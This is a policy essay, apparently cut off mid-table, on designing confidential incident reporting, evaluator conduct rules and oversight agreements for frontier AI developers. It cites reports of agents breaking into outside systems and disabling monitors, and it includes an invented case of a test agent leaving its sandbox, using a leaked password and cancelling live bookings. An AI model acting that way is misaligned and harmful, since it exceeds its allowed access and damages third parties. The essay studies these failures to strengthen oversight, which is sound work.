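Few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for developers or could. Developers pay them much more than a government can, often partly in shares. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its expertise now. Strict conduct rules make recruitment harder, so an overseer should drop any that give developers little protection.

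CAISSI should keep a ban on its staff owning shares in developers. The Code of Federal Regulations already lets an agency make its own rule against staff holding stock in the companies it regulates. CAISSI isn't a regulator, but its staff's findings could also move share prices, so the same ban makes sense. The ban should cover every frontier developer, because bad news about one can raise the value of another. It should also cover the main chip suppliers and cloud providers, and bets on model releases. Staff should be able to keep broad index funds that don't specialise in technology, even though these often hold large stakes in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia.

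The banks' 90-day deadline for selling may not work, however. An engineer who leaves a privately owned developer may be unable to sell her shares without its permission. Much of her wealth would then depend on a favour from a company she is supposed to oversee. A developer that joins the agreement should promise in advance to let the overseer's recruits sell on the same terms as other former employees. Until she has sold her shares, the engineer should not help oversee that developer or its direct rivals.

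Recusal has to cover information as well as decisions. Under the Federal Reserve's policy, an examiner allowed to keep a prohibited investment in a bank generally can't discuss or look at confidential information about that bank. An AI overseer should apply the same rule to an evaluator whose spouse works for a developer, or who has begun talking to one about a job. Evaluators should have to report such talks as soon as they begin.

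Recusals can leave a small office with too few specialists. Suppose an overseer has three specialists in interpreting a model's internal workings, and two of them used to work for the developer being assessed. If both step aside, one person does that part of the assessment and nobody can check her work. The overseer could let the former employees answer technical questions in writing, without seeing new information or helping to decide the outcome.

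*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Its summary of the proposal doesn't specify how long these periods should last. A year seems long enough for most technical secrets to go out of date, because developers replace their models within months. But it may be too short to stop evaluators from being lenient in the hope of a job, since a developer could still hire them in 13 months. A three-year ban would put off many recruits, because that long away from frontier work could end their careers.

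The bank rule also suits AI poorly because it stops an examiner from joining the bank she examined, which already knows its own secrets. An AI developer will worry more that its evaluator will join a rival. A reasonable rule would make anyone who handled a developer's most sensitive material wait six months before working for any frontier developer, and a year before working for a company they had assessed. It should apply to specialists too. The overseer should keep paying people during the waiting period if they can't find other suitable work, which would be expensive but would help with recruitment.

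Private auditors may be unable to enforce such a ban by contract. California generally voids agreements that stop people from taking a job with another employer, so a law may be needed to bind auditors who work there. Because developers pay their auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also recommend urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

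Before granting a security clearance, a government checks whether a person is likely to betray its secrets, looking at matters such as foreign ties, debts and past conduct. Someone can pass that check while holding shares in a developer or planning to join one. Clearances also take time and usually exclude foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the AI workforce. An overseer should require them for classified tests, such as those on weapons, and use ordinary background checks for work such as reviewing incident reports.

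Borrowed staff, such as the evaluators from other agencies who join CAISI's tests, need the same rules as the overseer's own staff. Each agency has its own ethics rules, so one evaluator may own shares that her colleague had to sell. Before a Federal Reserve bank lends out an examiner, it must check whether she has conflicts of interest with the bank she will examine. An AI agreement could require the same check for all borrowed staff.

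### Limits on what staff can see

Restricting access to sensitive material limits who can leak it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the developer's offices and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The other auditors then have to rely on their colleagues' account, and a challenge team can't test evidence it isn't allowed to read, so at least one of its members should have full access. Working at the developer's offices also increases evaluators' familiarity with the developer, so they should visit only for particular reviews and keep their desks at the overseer.

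Access logs record who opened which file and when. They can show that a staff member opened files on a developer she wasn't assigned to, and they narrow the list of suspects after a leak. The overseer should control the logs of its own staff's work. If the developer could read them, it could work out what the evaluators suspected and perhaps which of its employees had tipped them off. Instead, the developer could have the right to ask an independent reviewer to inspect the logs after a suspected leak.

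Some methods let evaluators get an answer without seeing the underlying data. CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on such methods in March 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. One approach is to send the question to the data:

1. The developer gives the overseer fake logs in the same format as the real ones.
2. The overseer writes a program, for example to count how often agents tried passwords they hadn't been given, and tests it on the fake logs.
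3. The developer checks that the program won't copy out customer data or reasoning traces, then runs it on the real logs.
4. The overseer receives the count.

The developer learns the question before it supplies the answer, so it could remove awkward logs first. To guard against this, the developer could send the overseer a digital fingerprint of the logs at the end of each day. This is a short code computed from the logs, and it would be different if they were later changed. The overseer could then check that the program ran on unaltered logs, but not that the logs were complete when the fingerprint was made. The method also covers only the questions an evaluator thinks to ask, so it could miss the most worrying incidents, which may be of a kind nobody expected.

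Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This could help evaluators find unexpected problems, because the system can read everything and describe whatever looks odd. But the evaluators would have to trust the summary. The system might overlook a problem, text in the logs might mislead it, and a developer that supplied the system could adjust what it reports.

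Evaluators could check the summaries by reading a random sample of the original logs on site. If the system missed problems in 5 percent of the logs, a sample of 60 would have a roughly 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. If it missed problems in only one log in a thousand, the chance would fall to about 6 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread carelessness but a poor way to detect a system that hides a few serious incidents. To find those incidents, the overseer still needs people who can search the original logs freely, and therefore still needs rules on their conduct.

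### CAISSI and the White House

None of these rules stops a political superior from asking for a briefing. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

An earlier account makes this more credible. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, a White House official described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier. The White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

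The centre was already in a weak position to resist pressure. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

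Critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The AP story doesn't identify any finding that officials changed, but outsiders would struggle to notice such a change because there are no published reports.

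CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the President, so the White House could always have asked for its findings through official channels. An informal arrangement mainly removes the record of such requests. If a request is formal, a developer or a congressional committee may later find out who asked for what, but a phone call to an evaluator may leave no trace. The caller may also never have seen the agreement's limits on use.

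Officials could harm a developer by using confidential findings against it when it has fallen out of favour, or by going easy on a favoured rival. Anthropic has reason to worry about the first risk after the government made it take two models offline in June.

CAISSI can't credibly promise independence from the White House under these conditions, but it could make narrower promises that a developer could check. It could keep a written record of every briefing it gives outside the centre, including who attended and which company's information it covered, and let an inspector general read it. The evaluators could sign their technical findings, and any superior who changed one would have to sign the change and give reasons. The centre could also tell developers within a few days of any change to its reporting lines, and let them pause new voluntary disclosures until they have seen the new terms.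 Until CAISSI makes these promises, a developer should assume that the White House can see anything it gives the centre.

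## What an overseer should refuse to promise

An overseer should not promise confidentiality, limited use or leniency without exceptions. Otherwise, it could learn that a model was about to cause serious harm and be unable to warn anybody, or have to excuse a company that broke the rules on purpose.

But exceptions also give a company's lawyers reasons to advise silence. In the first section's example, a promise of leniency that cuts the chance of action from 0.6 to 0.1 no longer persuades the company to report once it thinks the promise has more than a 0.4 chance of failing. Suppose an agreement has six exceptions, each of which ends all the overseer's promises, and the company thinks each has an independent 0.1 chance of applying. The chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47, so the company stays silent. If only three of the six can end leniency, the chance of losing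 it falls to about 0.27 and the company reports. Each exception should therefore end only the promise that causes the problem.

| Exception | What it lifts | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | Confidentiality towards people who can prevent the harm | Leniency and limits on use |
| Injured third parties | Confidentiality of the facts they need | Leniency, and confidentiality of everything else |
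| Legislators and inspectors general | Confidentiality towards them | Leniency, and confidentiality towards everyone else |
| Deliberate wrongdoing | Leniency, and limits on using the report as evidence | Confidentiality towards rivals and the press |
| Concealment | Leniency, and limits on using the report as evidence | Confidentiality towards rivals and the press |
| Repeated faults left unrepaired | Leniency for the latest incident, and limits on using its report | Protection for earlier reports |

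### Imminent danger and injured third parties

If a developer reports that its agent has posted a hospital's passwords on a public website, the overseer must be able to warn the hospital at once. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives three conditions that together justify acting before anyone is hurt: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the developing risk and the resulting harm. For example, a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but not see what that person does next.

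An exception to confidentiality for any "risk to public safety" would be too broad, since it would cover much of what frontier developers have to report. But developers often can't predict harm well enough to meet an exception that requires proof of it. Copying California's 24-hour rule, which is limited to death and serious injury, would leave out an agent about to erase a bank's records. When the exception applies, the overseer should share only what people need to prevent the harm, and the developer should keep its protection from penalties. Otherwise, developers would take the greatest risk when reporting the most urgent cases.

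People whose systems an agent has already entered also need to know, so that they can change passwords and look for damage. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how slowly companies have disclosed break-ins. After discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. An overseer that knew of such break-ins but had promised silence would help keep the victims uninformed.

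This exception should not be limited to people who can prove a loss, because victims may need the report to discover that they have suffered one. But it should not entitle everyone affected to the whole file, including the developer's analysis of its own mistakes. Victims need to know what the agent did and when, which data it reached, and how to check for lasting damage. SAFE, a proposal drawn up weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, calls for immediate notice to the affected organisation and notice to exposed customers within 72 hours, according to a summary by the technology company TinyFish. The developer should normally give the notice, but the overseer should do so if the developer misses the deadline.

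### Wrongdoing, concealment and unrepaired faults

A company shouldn't be able to plan a violation, profit from it and then escape punishment by reporting itself. Aviation programmes exclude intentional violations for this reason. But for AI, an exception for any suspected crime would be too broad. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal computer crime law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to establish when an AI system acts on its own. Investigators don't need that proof to open a case, however. If suspicion alone ended the promise, a developer whose agent broke into a server would have almost no protection.

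Requiring a criminal conviction would be too narrow, because a conviction can take years and many companies settle first. A workable compromise is to require a written finding that a person at the company, not just the model, acted intentionally. Someone outside the agency that wants to bring the case should make that finding.

The overseer offers protection in exchange for candour, so concealment has to end that protection. But this exception could also apply to honest mistakes in early reports. OpenAI has admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia sooner, instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. If a company could lose its protection over any error in a first report, its lawyers would insist on that kind of delay.

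Sidhu and colleagues would get round this by having companies label each report as initial, follow-up or final, and mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Concealment could then mean marking something as unknown when the company knew it, or failing to correct an answer after learning it was wrong. A definition limited to false statements would be too narrow, because a company can also mislead by deleting logs or describing a break-in without mentioning that an engineer had switched off the monitor.

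The exception for repeated faults is meant to stop a company from reporting the same problem every few months and never fixing it, as Southwest Airlines came close to doing. An exception for "similar incidents" would be too broad, because agents often get around restrictions and, on a loose reading, every developer would lose its protection within a year. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures and then checking that they have done so. The exception could apply when a developer misses a deadline in its plan and the fault causes another incident. A developer that made the agreed repair and found that it didn't work would stay protected but would have to give the overseer a better plan.

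### Legislators and inspectors general

Confidentiality can hide an overseer's failures as well as a company's, as it did before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Legislators also need the information companies report so that they can write better laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that if reports stay inside a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits. The paper criticises state laws that restrict what officials may share about companies' internal use of AI.

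If legislators can see only summaries, or if the overseer can refuse their requests, the overseer controls the evidence against itself. But access is too wide if every member and aide can take copies. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in its proceedings, so an agreement can't be used to punish a member for reading a report aloud there. The overseer has to rely on practical limits, such as letting named committees read the most sensitive files in a secure room. Those files can leave out model weights and working attack methods, since legislators rarely need them to judge whether the overseer did its job.

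An inspector general is a watchdog inside a federal agency with a legal right to the agency's records, and so is well placed to check whether the overseer followed up on warnings. But the president can remove most inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. An agreement should therefore give both inspectors and legislators access.

### What the public can learn from confidential reports

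An overseer can publish counts of incidents almost immediately. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends standard categories instead of written accounts, with each category broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports. With so few frontier developers, the overseer must keep companies from working out each other's figures. If it announces that two developers reported seven cases of agents disabling monitors, a developer that reported five knows the other reported two. Requiring at least three developers to contribute to any published figure would prevent this, unless two of them shared their numbers. The overseer must also avoid publishing totals that let readers calculate a withheld figure by subtraction.

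Even simple counts would add something new. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no reporting duty that requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare their models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

However, outsiders can learn little from counts about why an incident happened. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies examined what OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face attack. They wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, and how the agents' safeguards differed from those of public models. A line in a table wouldn't have prompted those questions. Serious incidents therefore need a written summary that explains the cause and the repair, even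 if it leaves out the company's name.

The overseer can delay the summary until it no longer helps attackers. The SAFE proposal would require public preliminary findings after 30 days and an update on repairs after 90, though nobody has formally adopted it and it offers companies no legal protection. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An overseer could likewise publish the summary once the developer fixes the problem or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and withhold details of any unfixed flaw. Without a deadline, a developer could keep the summary secret by never completing the repair.

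*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments support independent incident databases, which could be used to check what the industry reports. That would help with events that affect outsiders. But Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that existing databases often lack both company cooperation and the detail needed to learn from an incident. Such databases are also unlikely to contain near misses that stayed inside a developer.

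### Why employees must stay free to speak

The people who worked on an incident can tell whether the company's report is complete, which an overseer can't easily do. An agreement that silenced them would remove one of the best checks on the company's account. Copying the banking model of confidentiality could do this by accident, because that model binds the company and its staff as well as the overseer. Under such a rule, an engineer who told a legislator that her company's confidential report was false might be breaking the rule.

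Companies have used confidentiality agreements in this way. In 2015 the contractor KBR paid $130,000 to settle a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter with outsiders without permission from KBR's lawyers. The commission didn't know of anyone the statement had silenced, but objected to its likely effect. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped those terms in May 2024 after press reports.

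Existing law leaves gaps that an agreement could fill. Federal trade-secret law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and many near misses don't violate any law. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, so it might not cover a junior engineer who notices that a report omits something.

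The agreement should say that nothing in it restricts anyone from speaking to the overseer, another public authority, a legislator or their own lawyer. This protection should cover contractors, former employees and the overseer's own staff, who may be the first to see that the overseer is ignoring a warning. It needn't allow anyone to publish model weights or attack methods. The permitted recipients all have duties of confidentiality or a public role in checking the company, which should reassure companies that fear a disgruntled employee could use the clause to leak their secrets. Whether staff can go to the press is a harder question, and the agreement should leave it to existing law instead of adding new penalties.

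### Whether the state has to bargain

So far, the overseer has had to make promises to get disclosure. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, argues that governments should have the power to demand it. Wills proposes a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more information, interview employees and observe internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

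Wills argues that supervision suits AI because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules and because companies know far more about it than governments do. Supervisors could also see what models were doing inside a company before the public heard of them. He described many of the worst risks as speculative at the time, and saw supervision as a way to watch them without restricting development too early. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, says that some once-hypothetical risks are now documented. That strengthens the case for giving someone the power to inspect AI companies.

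A state with such powers would have to make developers fewer promises. A developer that disliked the terms couldn't decline to take part, as it can with CAISSI's tests. The developer would also have more to lose by hiding things. In the first section's example of a near miss that no outsider saw, a company without leniency reports only if the penalty for concealment is more than eleven times the loss from reporting. Few fines would be that large, but the loss of permission to train frontier models might be.

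This works only if the company believes the threat. If it thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that supervisors would revoke its licence over a hidden near miss, it will weigh the penalty at one-twentieth. Governments that use the company's models, or want it to stay ahead of foreign rivals, may find it hard to convince the company that they would revoke its licence.

Wills doesn't expect bargaining to disappear either. He thinks one advantage of supervision is that companies know openness can bring lighter treatment. That is also a promise of leniency, but it is unwritten, so companies can't rely on it and the public can't inspect it. The state would still need to promise strict confidentiality and rules for its own staff, because Wills warns that supervisors' files could attract hackers and that supervisors may defer to companies that can pay much higher salaries. It could more easily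 refuse to waive penalties, or to let developers negotiate over what it publishes and how long it tests a model.

Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a demanding test for using these powers. Regulators should use them only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets this test. Someone who believes incident reports and outside audits would be enough could accept the test and still disagree with him.

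Another objection to bargaining comes from the law professor Zephyr Teachout, who argues in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) that AI companies are using warnings about catastrophe to escape ordinary law, by asking for immunity from rules against collusion, a regulator for AI alone and an end to state laws. A short no-penalty window for near misses gives companies far less than that. But the objection has force against any federal statute that takes away the rights of states and injured people in exchange for reports, especially if a legislature could simply have required the reports.

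### How companies can comply without being candid

Supervisors can force a company to produce a report more easily than they can make the report useful. They can demand any document, but they have to know what to ask for, and they depend on the company to select and explain most of what they read. For example, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. It is still unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack.

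Wei and Heim give examples from older industries. When rules on car safety were vague about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, companies denied that defects existed, answered regulators in confusing language or said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One later voluntarily recalled its vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key.

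Better laws can prevent some of this. Arnold and Llerena observe that existing state laws on AI incidents require little more than a date and a brief summary. They want agencies to have the power to investigate and to update the requirements, because officials often don't know which details matter until after a serious event. They also point out that relying on goodwill is flawed because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty at least applies to secretive companies too.

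No law can easily make an engineer volunteer that a safeguard nearly failed, or explain which of a thousand log entries is worrying. Promises are more useful for getting that information. A legislature should therefore compel what an overseer can check, such as filing reports and keeping logs.

### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim's comparison is the broadest evidence on how compulsory and voluntary reporting work. They used a starting set of articles to find nine safety-critical American industries with well-established incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They deliberately selected reporting systems from these industries and classified them by seven features, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity and what happens after a report.

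They found that compulsory systems generally cover severe harm and usually send companies' reports to a regulator. Such systems can supply most of the reports a regulator receives. By one estimate they cite, manufacturers legally required to report submit 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Compulsory reporting may also change how companies behave. Kesari (2023), which they cite, found that making firms report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. In states that closed the encryption loophole, complaints about breaches fell 13.1 percent.

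A duty to report only severe harm would miss most incidents. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary. Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished, whether or not the law requires the report.

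Individuals often stay silent because they fear reprisals, and some keep that fear even when the reporting system is anonymous. Companies that report under a legal duty usually have to identify themselves, at least to the body that receives the report, so that it can ask questions and check that the problem was fixed. A frontier developer should also have to identify itself, since an overseer could hardly investigate an incident without knowing whose model was involved. Its employees should be able to report without giving their names.

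Wei and Heim conclude that penalties for failing to report may work in mandatory systems, while voluntary systems commonly offer limited protection from liability. In a survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. But physicians may not act as they say they would, and their fear of being sued may be a poor guide to how a large company with its own lawyers would decide.

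The comparison is also biased because it covers industries with well-established reporting. It can show what such systems have in common, but not that those features made them work. The struggling railway scheme is one of the few failures it includes. Wei and Heim also did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. Their results are most useful as a warning against relying on a single system, because eight of the nine industries have reporting beyond independent databases and many run several schemes at once.

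### How GovAI would encourage early, candid reports

GovAI's brief combines compulsion with a limited bargain. It recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, better record-keeping, and more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source. It also recommends covering incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. Finally, it recommends sharing the lessons of each incident across the industry, which the EU's rules don't routinely require.

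Several of these measures would make silence less attractive. If a company could trace the agent that attacked it, the responsible developer would be much more likely to be caught, which can make reporting worthwhile even without leniency. Developers would also gain less from a thin report if there were an independent investigator, because their account would no longer be the only one. GovAI notes that the investigations after recent incidents were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

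A drafter who sets up one of GovAI's trial safe harbours should specify whether it covers the reported incident or only the act of reporting. Kolt and colleagues describe a safe harbour that protects companies from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which a company might read the first way and an agency the second. The drafter should also set a deadline for "early" reporting, perhaps using the range in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A short notice could meet the deadline, as under the EU's code.

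Near misses are a good place to start a pilot, because nobody has been hurt and leniency takes less away from the public. The overseer could compare how quickly and fully developers report near misses with how they report incidents outside the pilot. It would have to check how developers classify events, since a company could call a harmful incident a near miss to get the protection.

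## A sample agreement, applied to one incident

The nine clauses below show how the promises and exceptions described so far could fit into one agreement. They are in plain language, and lawyers would have to turn them into binding terms. The parties are a frontier developer and an overseer, in this case a US government testing centre. Because the centre has no penalties to waive, the FTC and the Justice Department (the "signing agencies") also sign the clauses that limit what government may do with a report. If they refuse, clauses 3 and 4 give the developer very little protection.

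### The clauses

> 1. Reports. The developer will report every control incident to the overseer within 24 hours of when it detected the incident or should have. It will send a full account within 30 days, and report near misses monthly. Within 72 hours of the same starting point, it will tell any affected organisation what the agent did. It will keep the logs until the overseer closes the case. Reports of older incidents will not count as late if the developer makes them during the first 90 days of this agreement.

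The clause uses the federal definitions of a control incident and a near miss. A drafter could instead list the events to report, as European aviation law does, but a list will miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of yet. The separate deadline for affected organisations follows guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as three different practices. That guidance is voluntary, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims dangerously exposed.

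> 2. Confidentiality. The overseer will keep the developer's reports and its own findings confidential. It may share them with named officials at the signing agencies, contractors who accept these terms in writing, the inspector general and two named committees of Congress. If anyone else demands them, it will tell the developer within two working days. Nothing in this agreement stops an employee of either side from speaking to a public authority, a legislator or their own lawyer.

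Some officials would prefer to share reports with any federal agency that has a use for them. An agency that protects power grids might recognise a pattern the overseer had missed. But each extra recipient could follow leads from the report, and most would not have signed clause 3.

> 3. Use. The overseer and the signing agencies may use a report only to find the cause of an incident, get the fault repaired, warn people at risk and count incidents. They will not use the report, or evidence they find through it, to penalise the developer. They will not use the report to choose suppliers, plan offensive operations or train models.

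A weaker version would ban only direct use. Agencies would be more willing to sign it, because their investigators wouldn't have to prove where each lead came from. The developer's lawyers would probably respond by putting less in the reports.

> 4. Penalties. The signing agencies will not penalise the developer for an incident that it reported on time, stopped at once and repaired as agreed. If the developer reported late, the agencies may seek up to half the usual penalty, using evidence they found independently. The agencies may still use their powers to require repairs. The developer will not punish employees for reporting in good faith, or for honest mistakes that they report themselves.

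Kolt and colleagues suggest an arrangement that could replace the waiver. Each developer would make an upfront payment, like a bond, and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. This would suit an overseer that can't persuade the FTC or the Justice Department to sign, because the incentive would come from the refund instead of from waiving another agency's penalty. But the payment would have to be very large to matter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and somebody would have to judge whether the developer was acting in good faith.

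> 5. Exceptions. The developer loses its protection under clauses 3 and 4 for an incident if an independent reviewer finds that someone at the company intended it, that the company concealed facts about it, or that a fault the company had not repaired by an agreed deadline caused it. If an incident kills or seriously injures someone, the signing agencies may investigate and penalise as usual, but may not quote the report as evidence. The overseer may always warn people in danger and give affected organisations the facts they need.

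The hardest choice here is whether to withdraw leniency after a serious injury. Keeping it would encourage quick reports when they matter most. But serious injuries are hard to hide, and laws in California, New York and the EU already require developers to report many of them. The public would be giving up penalties for information it would probably get anyway.

> 6. Staff. The overseer's staff will not own shares in frontier developers. Anyone who has handled the developer's most sensitive material will wait six months before joining any frontier developer, and a year before joining this one. The overseer will keep a record of who opens each file and of every briefing it gives outside its own office.

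The overseer could instead rely on staff to declare their interests and step aside, which would make recruitment easier but could leave a small office short of specialists.

> 7. Publication. The overseer will publish combined figures for all developers every quarter. It will publish a summary of each incident that affected an outside organisation within 14 days of confirming the repair, and no later than 90 days after the first notice. The developer may correct facts and point out trade secrets, but may not change the conclusions.

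Brundage and colleagues also want audited companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. If the developer wrote the public summary and the overseer added comments, readers might get more technical detail, since the developer's engineers know the system best, but the developer would choose what to emphasise.

> 8. Remedies. If the overseer or a signing agency breaks clause 2 or 3, it will tell the developer within 24 hours of finding out. The signing agencies will not use the material in any case against the developer, and they will return or delete their copies where the law allows. The developer may pause voluntary disclosures until the overseer has fixed the problem, and may sue for damages.

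The simplest substitute is a right to leave the agreement. An agency could sign an agreement with that right much sooner, because its lawyers wouldn't have to approve promises about evidence or money. But leaving would do nothing about the information that had already got out.

> 9. Expiry. This agreement lasts three years, and either side may leave on 90 days' notice. Everything the developer discloses before the agreement ends stays protected afterwards.

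Companies tend to want longer terms. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries are asking Congress to extend the liability protections for sharing cyber threat data through 2035. A long term makes it worth building systems around the agreement. But developers replace their models several times in three years, and both sides will want to correct clauses that work badly. The last sentence of the clause removes much of the danger of a short term.

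### The invented incident, day by day

Suppose the developer is testing an agent that manages freight bookings on a practice copy of a shipping company's website. On day 0 the copy crashes. The agent finds the real website, logs in with a password an engineer left in the test files, and cancels 14 live bookings. The episode resembles the visa applications Hoefer describes, except that this agent does some real damage.

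- On day 1 the shipping company's staff notice the missing bookings, assume a clerical error and enter them again.
- On day 24, at 10 a.m., an engineer at the developer is searching the logs for something else and finds the logins. She stops the test, saves the logs and tells her manager.
- On day 25, at 9 a.m., the developer sends the overseer its first notice. It estimates that the agent cancelled 13 bookings and marks the cause as unknown.
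- On day 26 the developer tells the shipping company which account the agent used and which bookings it cancelled, and advises it to change the password. The company finds a fourteenth cancellation, and the developer corrects its notice. An honest correction like this is not concealment.
- On day 31 two officials at the overseer accept the report, after one of them has checked that the test has stopped. The developer agrees to remove live passwords from its test files and to block test agents from all but a few approved websites.
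- On day 50 the developer sends its full account and says it has finished the repair.
- On day 60 the overseer reruns the test against a decoy website and confirms that the agent can't reach it.
- On day 72 the overseer publishes a summary that names neither company.

Each deadline has its own clock, and most of them start only when the developer detects the incident:

| Clock | Starts | Limit | Time taken |
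|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | When the agent acts, day 0 | None | 24 days |
| First notice to the overseer | Detection, day 24 | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| Notice to the shipping company | Detection, day 24 | 72 hours | 2 days |
| Full account | Detection, day 24 | 30 days | 26 days |
| Publication | First notice, day 25 | 90 days, or 14 days after the overseer confirms the repair | 47 days, and 12 days after confirmation |

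The agreement sets no fixed time limit for detection because a company can't promise to notice everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Most of those incidents didn't involve rogue agents, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, a missed alert doesn't prove carelessness. The overseer should record the 24 days and ask why the monitors missed the logins.

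The developer gets the full protection of clauses 2, 3 and 4. The FTC can't fine it over the incident, even if the shipping company complains. The engineer who found the logins is safe too, and so is the colleague who left the password in the files, if he reports his own mistake. But the shipping company and California's attorney general didn't sign the agreement, so either could still sue.

### Changing one fact at a time

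First, suppose one of the developer's monitors had flagged the login on day 2 but nobody read the alert. The developer should have detected the incident then, so its notice was due on day 3 and arrived 22 days late. The signing agencies may now seek up to half the usual penalty, but they need independent evidence, such as a complaint from the shipping company.

Suppose instead that the report was on time, but an agent had entered another company's website the same way four months earlier. Managers knew, didn't report it, and wrote in the full account that nothing similar had happened before. Once the independent reviewer finds concealment, the developer loses its protection from penalties for the shipping incident, and the signing agencies can use the report as evidence. The earlier incident never had protection, because nobody reported it. If the managers hadn't known about the earlier incident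 because it had gone unnoticed in the logs, there would be no concealment.

Finally, suppose one of the cancelled bookings was an insulin delivery, and a patient became seriously ill before the replacement arrived. The signing agencies may investigate as usual and follow leads from the report. The overseer can immediately tell the clinic what happened. The developer may have to report the event under state law if officials consider it a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

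| | Original facts | Unread alert on day 2 | Concealed earlier incident | Seriously injured patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality towards rivals and the press | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until publication |
| Use of the report against the developer | None | None | Allowed | Leads only |
| Penalty from the signing agencies | None | Up to half | Up to the full amount | Up to the full amount |
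| Private lawsuits | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, and likely to be larger |

None of the changes affects the developer's earlier reports. If one bad incident removed protection from all of them, a developer with a long record of candour would have the most to lose by reporting again.

### Measuring whether it works

Suppose five developers sign the agreement and the overseer collects these figures in its first year. All of them are invented.

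| Measure | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, including near misses | 40 | 52 | 45 | 30 |
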